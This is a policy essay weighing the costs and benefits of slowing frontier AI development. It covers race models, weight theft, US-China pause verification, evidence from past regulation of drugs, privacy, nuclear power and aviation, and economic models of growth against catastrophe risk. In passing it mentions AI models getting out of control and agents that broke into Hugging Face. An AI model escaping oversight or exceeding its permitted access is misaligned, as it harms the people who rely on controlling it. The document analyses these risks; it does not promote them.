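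In the model described by UChicago Harris (2026), dividing the same resources among more firms makes development both faster and more dangerous. But if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. This contradicts the usual assumption that restraint by one side only encourages the other. The result may not apply to China, whose government could value overtaking the United States more than a company values overtaking a competitor.

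The model also gives a reason to be careful with limits on compute. In the model, extra resources always speed up development, but they can also lower the risk when there are few competitors, because firms spend some of the extra on safety. Limiting a company's total compute could therefore raise the risk in cases where limiting only its capability research would not.

People seem to behave much as these models predict. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even when it carried the highest private risk. But they were playing for small stakes, and a head of state has advisers and more time to think.

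### Leads that a rival can steal

Moving fast protects a lead only if rivals cannot steal the resulting models. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The laboratories could not then slow down, even if they saw their models getting out of control, because a rival would be running the same ones. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

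Suppose such a pause lasts three months, makes theft impossible and shortens a seven-month lead by three months. It would preserve more of the expected lead than continuing would if the chance of a theft that wipes out the lead would otherwise be above 3/7, or 43 percent. If the rival gains only half a month for each month of the pause, as in Gan's example, the threshold is 21 percent.

Better security might take far longer than three months, and nobody outside the laboratories and intelligence agencies can estimate the chance of theft well. A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, so theft would not erase the American lead in compute. But the argument reverses part of premise 4, because an insecure laboratory that advances faster risks having a more valuable model stolen.

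Some safety rules would protect the lead. Astral Codex Ten points out that SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they secure their unreleased models, and that chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. Such rules could extend the lead on balance, since they delay development by only a few days.

### What an agreement would limit

If the rival stops too, the leader can stop without being overtaken. Dung (2025) argues in *Against racing to AGI* that the main reason to race, to keep an adversary from gaining a decisive advantage, is an equally good reason to cooperate, since an agreement could prevent this with less risk.

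Scher and colleagues have drafted a detailed agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, the usual measure of the computing used in training. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the limit would ban training even some models that already exist, though people could keep using them.

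The restriction would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At about 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would need two years to reach the prohibited level of computation. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the few factories that make them. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the chips to check whether the chips were training models or only running them.

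Research is harder to check than hardware. Better algorithms could make a model trained below the limit as dangerous as a larger one, so the draft also restricts some AI research and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also think other countries would have to join, because the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if the US and China paused alone.

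Even good inspections may not keep such an agreement stable. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the two countries would pause in 2035 with models as capable as top human experts, then resume in 2040. Gan asks how long a pause like this could last if each side must be able to respond when it catches the other cheating.

Because compute keeps growing during the pause, a follower that breaks the agreement on the first day needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, but one that waits two years needs only 5.7 months. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the follower needs less than 6.9 months to catch up.

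| Conditions | How long both sides would support the pause |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No pause at all |

None of these comes close to five years. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what monitoring would cost or how much either government values avoiding a catastrophe. The general point still seems sound, and it suggests that a long pause should also limit the growth of compute, because the follower's time to catch up would not shrink this way if its stock of chips stopped growing.

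Gan counts the resources that inspections would use but leaves out the military secrets they might expose. The loss of secrecy could be large, because the same data centers may serve an army or an intelligence agency. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium in the model, so an agreement could benefit both sides and still never begin.

A separate RAND model of the race to artificial general intelligence suggests that incentives will keep favoring acceleration. In 2024, Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes. He wrote this before the heads of the leading American companies asked for limits, but he was writing mainly about governments, whose positions have changed less.

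### China's position and the autumn talks

Xi Jinping supports cooperation on AI safety in general terms. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, he said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to *Xi meets Trump* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Its account contains no limit on training, compute or capabilities. China had dismissed the American proposals for pacing.

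These positions are compatible. Amodei's version of pacing would keep the export controls in place, and Beijing has little reason to accept a freeze that preserves its disadvantage in chips. Beijing might prefer an offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but the United States would then give up part of the compute lead that lets it slow down without falling behind.

At a summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The summit produced no binding agreement, and Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields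 AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026).

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed at the Shenzhen meeting to establish minimum guardrails, but Xinhua's account does not mention any. The same day, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Any guardrails are therefore probably informal.

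A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips also took effect that day. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) saw few concrete gains for Trump and expected little more from the leaders' next meeting, at the G20 in Miami in December. An incident channel does not slow anyone's AI development, but it could still be useful, since the two sides would need some way to raise suspected violations of any later agreement.

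### Which restrictions survive

The strategic argument gives almost no reason to reject requirements for testing, disclosure and security. They shorten the lead by days, and the security rules may protect months of it. A 14-day waiting period is also hard to oppose on these grounds. The longer of Lifland's two estimates is a delay of about four weeks, which would shrink the lead by less than four weeks if China progresses partly by copying.

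A 60 to 90 day waiting period is harder to judge. Lifland's longer estimate of the resulting delay is 3.5 to 5 months, which would use up at least half of a seven-month lead if China keeps its own pace. If each month of delay shortens the lead by only half a month, more than four months would remain. Someone who expects a short lead to be decisive once AI improves itself could reasonably reject the waiting period, or accept it only with tighter chip controls.

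The argument is strongest against a strict compute cap or a halt of a year or more that binds only American companies. Either could use up the entire lead, and the United States would then have less to offer China in a negotiation. The argument is also strong against a national ban on AI agents, because China already puts its effort into applying AI and would face no such ban. A short halt to secure the laboratories is easier to defend if it ends when the security is in place or when China is close to catching up.

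The objection does not apply to an agreement that also binds China, because premise 4 assumes that rivals remain free to continue. To oppose such an agreement, opponents of restriction have to argue that China would refuse it or cheat. They may be right, but the United States has not yet tested this by proposing specific limits with inspections.

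## What past restrictions on technology cost and gained

No government has yet slowed frontier AI with a binding rule, so both sides argue from earlier technologies. Opponents of restriction cite Europe's data protection law and the decline of nuclear power, while supporters cite drug testing and aviation safety. Economists have measured some of the effects, but rarely both the costs and the benefits of the same rule.

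### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which EU countries began enforcing on May 25, 2018, gives Europeans rights over nearly all data about them. Firms need a legal ground, such as consent, to use the data, and fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available fell by 32 percent between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018, and the rate of new releases fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much as the total, so GDPR probably deterred some future hits as well as less promising apps, as would happen if developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32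 percent of the value they get from apps, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

According to a response from the University of Oxford (2022), Google caused most of the disappearances. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove outdated apps, its first clean-up in ten years. The number of apps started falling well before the law took effect, and 116,654 disappeared in a single day. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and it lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, much the same as before.

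This objection weakens the figure for lost apps more than the figure for new ones. New apps also fell by half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. A crowded market might explain it, and no unaffected app store exists for comparison, because the law covers any developer with European users. The most direct evidence is a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey missed developers who had left the business.

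Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared monthly venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply, European start-ups closed 26.1 percent fewer deals relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The drop was about 31 percent for start-ups that relied more on data.

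A relative drop can exaggerate the loss if investors move their money from one region to the other. If Europe and America each have 100 deals and ten move from Europe to America, Europe loses 10 percent of its deals but falls 18 percent relative to America. The study found a similar drop relative to the rest of the world, so moves to America probably do not explain most of the drop.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) then separated investors by location. The number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent, while the 13 percent fall for European investors was not statistically significant. Uncertainty about what the law required was probably part of the problem, because compliance costs alone should have made both groups pull back about equally. That uncertainty is harder to resolve from another continent.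 Americans also invested in more deals led by Europeans, who presumably understood the law better.

In *Economic research on privacy regulation*, Johnson (2023) reports that most economic research on the GDPR has found harm to firms, especially small ones, but that the evidence on innovation is mixed. Johnson warns that any other shock to the European economy after May 2018 would bias many of the results.

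Few studies measure the benefits. CNIL's *Cybersecurity* (2025) estimates that the GDPR's duty to tell people about serious data breaches has prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses from identity theft across the EU since 2018. That is only one to three euros per person, but the estimate covers just one provision and one type of crime. CNIL is the French regulator that enforces the GDPR, so it has an interest in showing that the law works.

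### Drug approval

From 1938, American drug companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. Amendments passed in 1962 also required proof that the drug worked, gave the agency control over clinical trials, and removed the time limit on its decisions.

Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, after the 1962 US drug amendments. Peltzman used data from the earlier years to fit a model in which the number of new drugs depended mainly on market size. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962 without the amendments, so he attributed the entire shortfall to them. After subtracting what patients saved by no longer buying ineffective drugs, he estimated that the net cost was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

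This method wrongly attributes to the law anything else that reduced innovation after 1962. Researchers may have already made the easier discoveries, and companies may have become more cautious on their own. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas therefore compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971.

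| New drugs per $1 million of research | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.039 | 5.9-fold |
| Britain | 0.408 | 0.144 | 2.8-fold |

If American research would otherwise have declined as much as British research did, the amendments made each new drug about 2.1 times as expensive to develop (5.9/2.8). More detailed calculations by Grabowski and colleagues give a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, more than a third of the total rise in cost. These figures are probably somewhat low, because Britain tightened its own rules in 1963 and British companies also developed drugs for the American market. The comparison confirms that the law had a large effect, but not that it caused the whole decline.

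Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness, is the usual example of what drug testing prevents. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Companies sold it in 46 countries, but the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it in the United States. As Peltzman points out, the agency kept it off the market under the older law. Thalidomide is therefore strong evidence for safety review before sale, but little evidence for or against the requirements added in 1962. Peltzman's cost estimate leaves out any effect of those requirements on safety.

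A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. According to *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, earlier access to drugs produced economic benefits equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the agency later withdrew as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first is converted from economic benefits. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerating vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

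Loosening the rules for medical devices also seems to have worked well. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of device that the FDA had moved into a less strict category with types it had not. Innovation increased, especially among small firms, and severe adverse events did not. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, reports that moving devices out of the strictest category added 2.3 new devices a year to a base of 0.5, but describes the safety results as mixed and somewhat noisy. The FDA had years of experience with these devices before it relaxed the rules, whereas regulators have no such record for a frontier model with new abilities.

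### Nuclear power

American reactors became much more expensive while regulators were tightening safety rules. In a 2016 study, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that construction costs nearly tripled among reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Costs fell in South Korea, which also regulated its reactors but built the same designs repeatedly. Critics objected that the study left out interest, which can be a large part of the cost when construction takes a decade.

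In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT analyzed why nuclear construction costs had risen in the United States. More than half of the rise from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" costs such as engineering and supervision. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. But soft costs and regulatory costs overlap, since a rule that changes halfway through construction also makes engineers redo their work. Regulation probably explains a substantial part of the increase, but no study has convincingly isolated its share.

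Fewer reactors meant more pollution where fossil fuels supplied the electricity instead. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from European power stations kills about 24.5 people per terawatt-hour of coal power and 2.8 for gas. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, replacing it with coal would cause about 190 more deaths a year, and replacing it with gas about 22. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen used similar rates in 2013 to estimate that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths since 1971, assuming that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the same electricity.

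After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close its nuclear reactors. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha modeled which power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They estimated that the closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by additional air pollution. This safety policy seems to have caused more deaths than it prevented, unless it averted a very large accident.

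### Aviation

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required American pilots to have federal licenses and aircraft to pass federal inspection. The industry had lobbied for it because it believed crashes by untrained pilots were scaring away passengers and insurers. The number of airline passengers rose from about 6,000 in 1926 to roughly 400,000 in 1930.

This is weak evidence that the rules caused the growth. The law applied to the whole country at once, so there is no unregulated region to compare it with. The government was also paying airlines to carry mail, aircraft were improving, and Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic had made flying popular. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that fatal crashes before 1978 had little or no effect on demand for the airline involved. Passengers may have trusted regulators to keep every airline safe, or they may not have thought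 about safety when they bought tickets.

Aviation shows that an industry can grow quickly under strict safety rules, and that people can die when review fails. After regulators left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, two crashes killed 346 people, and American authorities grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Amodei wants regulators to treat frontier models like airplanes, with independent tests before release and the power to block a model that fails. His proposal would limit that power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

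### Missing products and missing disasters

Products that a rule keeps off the market leave no sales records, so economists have to infer the loss from a comparison, such as with earlier apps or drugs sold in Britain. Prevented disasters are even harder to detect. If an unregulated technology has a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, there is an 82 percent chance (0.99^20) that no disaster happens in 20 years. Twenty years without a disaster under a safety rule is therefore almost no evidence about whether the rule was necessary.

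Studies of past rules are likely to measure lost products better than prevented disasters, particularly rare ones. This gives opponents of restriction more numbers to cite, but it does not mean that the costs were larger than the benefits. With thalidomide, Americans could see what they had avoided because other countries sold the drug. There would be no such comparison for an AI catastrophe that affected every country.

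The choice of examples is selective too. Governments regulate technologies that already seem dangerous, and people remember the rules that failed or succeeded dramatically.

### Why frontier developers are different

The GDPR harmed app development mainly by discouraging thousands of small entrants, any of which might have made a hit app. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, who spend billions on training and can afford lawyers and auditors. A rule that applied only to them would deter few start-ups directly, but it could still affect the many smaller firms that build products on frontier models, because they would have to wait for better ones.

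Drug companies can develop hundreds of drugs at once, so delaying one need not delay the others. Each frontier model helps to build the next, so delays can add up. In this respect, the losses from restricting frontier AI may be larger than the history of drug approval suggests.

The comparison with drugs may also understate the benefit of restricting AI. An unsafe drug mostly harms the people who take it, and regulators can withdraw it. A model could cause harm while its developer is still testing it, before any rule about finished products applies, and the harm could reach people who never used it. Even a careful measurement of what regulation cost the drug industry therefore does not give a percentage that applies to frontier AI.

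### The measured effects of AI rules

The best measurement so far comes from Italy, where the data protection authority used its GDPR powers to block ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. The output of Italian developers fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered as people used tools to get around the block. The study shows that suddenly removing a tool disrupts work, but it is weak evidence about the cost of delaying a model that nobody uses yet.

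Much less is known about the EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Its most burdensome requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2021 Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, forecast that the law would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the European Commission's cost study replied that Mueller had treated their upper limit as a typical cost.

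That dispute remains unsettled because the high-risk duties have never applied. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the duties were due to start. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Some companies had probably already paid to prepare, and others may have postponed products, but no one can measure the effect of the duties themselves until they apply.

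Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation and, for the most powerful models, to assess risks. The Commission could not fine developers for violations until August 2026, so there are only a few months of data under full enforcement. The effect of SB 53, California's disclosure law, which took effect in January 2026, is hard to measure because all the leading American developers do business in California, leaving no similar group outside the law to compare them with. Figures presented as measured effects of these laws on frontier progress are therefore probably forecasts.

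### What makes a rule expensive

A broad rule costs more because it applies to many firms that pose little danger. The GDPR covers small games as well as social networks, and Johnson finds that smaller firms suffered more. But a narrow rule can miss dangers its drafters did not foresee, which is one reason Amodei opposed detailed AI legislation in 2023 and 2024.

Uncertainty about a rule adds to its cost because firms and investors hold back until they know what it requires. The retreat of American venture capital from Europe fits this pattern, and builders of nuclear plants faced a similar problem when requirements changed during construction. Setting clear standards before a rule takes effect would avoid some of this cost without weakening the rule.

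Slow approval delays even the products that regulators eventually accept. Average FDA approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. In one of Grabowski and colleagues' models, the cost of a new drug rises with approval time to the power of 0.46, so this increase made each drug about 1.86 times as expensive, or (27/7)^0.46. Approval time partly reflects tougher requirements, so faster paperwork alone would not have saved the whole amount.

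A rule without an expiry date can outlast its purpose. The evidence for this is weaker, because none of these studies compares otherwise similar rules with and without expiry dates. The 1962 drug amendments are still in force, whereas the law that sped up FDA reviews needs renewal every five years, which makes Congress reconsider it.

By these standards, a 14-day waiting period for frontier models should be a small burden, since it is short and easy to understand. A risk ceiling could be a heavy burden even though it covers few companies, because developers would not know how assessors will judge a model or how long approval will take. Making approval automatic after a deadline would reduce that uncertainty, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model. Kelsey faced such a deadline with thalidomide, and kept the drug off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete,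 which restarted the review period.

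## Weighing growth against the risk of catastrophe

Premise 5 compares lost output with a disaster that may never happen, so testing it requires a model that measures both in the same unit. Economists usually base that unit on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of dying is worth about $100,000. Most of the models below treat a catastrophe as everyone dying.

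### Jones's gamble

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, imagines that society can run advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption per person at the rate g but carries a hazard δ that AI kills everyone. After T years society stops, and the survivors keep their higher consumption. Expected welfare is proportional to

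e^(−δT) × u(c), with c = c₀ × e^(gT)

The first factor is the chance of surviving. Utility, u(c), measures how good life is at consumption c, and death counts as zero. One more year of AI costs δ × u(c) through the added risk and gains g × c × u′(c) through growth, where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the two are equal, which is when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

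The left side is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. For the average American it is about 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. With growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent a year, the right side is 10. Society should therefore run AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

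How long that takes depends on risk aversion, γ. At γ = 1 utility is logarithmic, so doubling a person's income always adds the same amount of well-being. The value of life then rises slowly, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before the value of life reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. At γ = 2 extra income loses its value much faster as people get richer, so consumption has to rise by 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction. At γ = 3 the figures are 2.4 years and 2 percent.

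In Jones's model, risk aversion affects when to stop running AI but not whether to start. Running it for the first year is worthwhile only if the annual growth rate is more than six times the annual risk of catastrophe, so growth of 10 percent justifies a risk of up to 1.7 percent a year. At 2 percent a year, the best choice is never to start. If AI added 2 points of growth instead of 10, the highest justifiable risk would be a third of a percent a year. Jones describes the risks of 1 and 2 percent as "completely made up", so the sharp change in the best choice between them is the more useful result.

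This first model is too strict if the danger lasts only a year or two but the growth continues. Jones therefore also considers a one-time risk at adoption, after which growth rises permanently from 2 to 10 percent. The table shows the highest risk worth taking, including in the extreme case where AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
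|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 27 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |

Jones finds the results for logarithmic utility unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses a γ above 1. In later slides, Jones (2025) gives the cutoff for a γ of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", which matches the working paper only for a γ of 3. He explains the low cutoffs by pointing out that people need more years to enjoy what they already have rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

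### Why longer life matters more than income

The case of γ = 2 shows where these numbers come from. If today's consumption equals 1, utility is 7 − 1/c. Life today scores 6, and no income, however large, can raise it above 7. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year and gives each person a yearly death rate m of 1 percent. With growth g, the total value of the future is then

7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

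The value of the future is 325 with ordinary growth of 2 percent and 342 with growth of 10 percent. The maximum, with infinite consumption, is 350. Even growth of 10 percent therefore improves the future by only about 5 percent, which is not worth a gamble with more than a 5 percent chance of death. For growth of 4 percent, near the baseline that Moll and Imas expect, the highest acceptable chance of death falls to 2.5 percent.

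Halving the death rate raises average life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the total to 458. The cutoff rises to 29 percent, nearly all of it because of the extra years, since it would still be 26 percent with ordinary growth of 2 percent. Cutting the death rate by one tenth, without any extra growth, justifies a risk of 5.2 percent, slightly more than a fivefold increase in growth justifies. The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra income but not of extra years, and to someone who wants to stay alive, dying of cancer is as bad as dying in an AI catastrophe.

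Opponents of restriction thus have a much better argument from medicine than from GDP. Even if AI raised growth at once but slow clinical trials kept it from halving the death rate for 15 years, the cutoff at γ = 2 would still be 24 percent. The argument is weaker in assuming that AI will halve the death rate at all, since regulators have not yet fully approved any drug that AI discovered.

Jones also compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If the same cures could arrive five years later at half the risk, a cutoff of 29 percent would not be a reason to reject waiting. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can be lowered. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a forum post by Houlden (2024), extends the model to include pauses and safety progress. A programming error affected the post's original results on pauses, and the corrected results show that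 pausing is the best choice in some cases.

Jones also assumes that a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases, but many people consider extinction worse because nobody would be left to carry on. On their view, the cutoffs should be lower than Jones's.

### Paying for safety instead of waiting

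A government could also let companies build AI at full speed and spend money on making it safe. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares this spending with the response to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. In the baseline case, the risk of extinction within ten years is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that the best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with other inputs, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent is best in 65 percent of the simulations, and spending nothing is best in 33 percent.

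These amounts look much too high. Ten years of spending at 15.8 percent costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft seems to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of only one year. If the calculation included all ten years of costs, the baseline case would justify no spending.

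The value of a life can still be used to judge safety spending. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. Achieving that reduction would be easy if the risk is 10 percent and safety research works well, but nearly impossible if the risk is 0.1 percent. Jones counts only people alive today, and giving any weight to later generations would justify spending more.

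### Adopting slowly in order to learn

The discussion so far assumes that society knows the risk from the start and learns nothing more. Learning can make delay worthwhile even when adopting a technology immediately is better than rejecting it. Suppose a technology has a 90 percent chance of being harmless and bringing benefits worth 200, and a 10 percent chance of causing irreversible harm worth 500. Adopting it immediately is worth 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 500, or 130. If waiting a year would reveal which case is true, society could adopt the technology only if it were harmless, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 200 / 1.05, or 171, at a discount rate of 5 percent. If the year would reveal nothing, waiting is worth only 130 / 1.05, or 124.

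Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this kind of reasoning to transformative technologies. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, they conclude that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks over time. The argument depends on irreversibility, because if society could undo the damage, it could adopt the technology everywhere at once and withdraw it when something went wrong.

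Gan contrasts this with work by Joshua Gans, in which society learns by using the technology. That generally favors faster adoption. Frontier AI seems to involve both kinds of learning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face exposed a problem that developers might not have found by waiting. But finding out why a model misbehaves takes time, even if nobody builds a stronger one.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm scaling up a technology that may be good or bad. The firm can't scale it back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it tends to scale up too fast because it cares too little about the harm or gains too much from success. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants.

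Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case. In each period the regulator caps how far the firm may have scaled up the technology, setting the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself and adjusting it as new information arrives. The cap stops the firm from going faster than this. If the firm goes slower, it does so because it sees value in waiting in case bad news arrives, and society benefits from that caution even more than the firm does. The regulator therefore does at least as well as it would by running the technology with its own information.

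If the number of technology levels is finite, this is also the only rule that both provides that guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway. For example, a rule that rewarded a firm for going right up to the cap could provide the same guarantee, but the regulator would later want to drop the reward, because without it the firm would sometimes stop earlier, which is better for society.

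The theorem supports a kind of rule more than any particular speed, because the right cap depends on how dangerous the regulator thinks the technology is. Amodei's proposed waiting period is closer to an adaptive limit than a fixed 14 days would be, because an agency could lengthen it. The model has only one firm, so a regulator worried about a foreign rival might have to set a higher cap.

### The distant future

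*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a seemingly overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilization could support 10^10 people around each star, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential human lives.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes a tiny part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the future would last a billion years, the same arithmetic justifies a one-year pause that lowers the risk by one in a billion.

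For anyone who counts possible future people in full and barely discounts their lives, this reverses premise 3. Delay would lose an enormous amount of value, but extinction would lose so much more that delay hardly matters by comparison. This doesn't make every pause good, because Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential. A 1 percent chance that a pause becomes permanent could therefore be as bad as a 1 percent chance of extinction.

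When Jones lowers the discount rate, with infinite consumption and γ = 2, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't affect the death rate, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves it. The second result seems to contradict Bostrom, but Jones compares developing AI with giving up the longer lives forever, while Bostrom compares it with getting them somewhat later. A slowdown or temporary pause is closer to Bostrom's comparison, and only a permanent ban fits Jones's.

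### People who are alive now

The 2003 paper makes an exception for people who think our obligations are mainly to those who already exist. They should also care about speed, because people alive today may die before the benefits arrive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this exception. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and notes that about 170,000 people die every day.

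The simplest version compares launching superintelligence immediately with never doing so. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured aging and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

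The more useful version allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Each year of waiting reduces the chance of disaster, but 2.5 percent of people die before they can benefit. If m₀ is that death rate, m₁ the much lower one after a successful launch, and r the rate at which the risk declines, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

This follows from Bostrom's equation for the best waiting time. The equation does not contain the initial risk, which affects only how long the wait takes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the waiting times below, and the last column comes from the equation.

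| Fall in risk per year | Wait if the risk starts at 5 percent | At 20 percent | At 50 percent | At 80 percent | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69 percent |
| 10 percent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19 percent |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4 percent |
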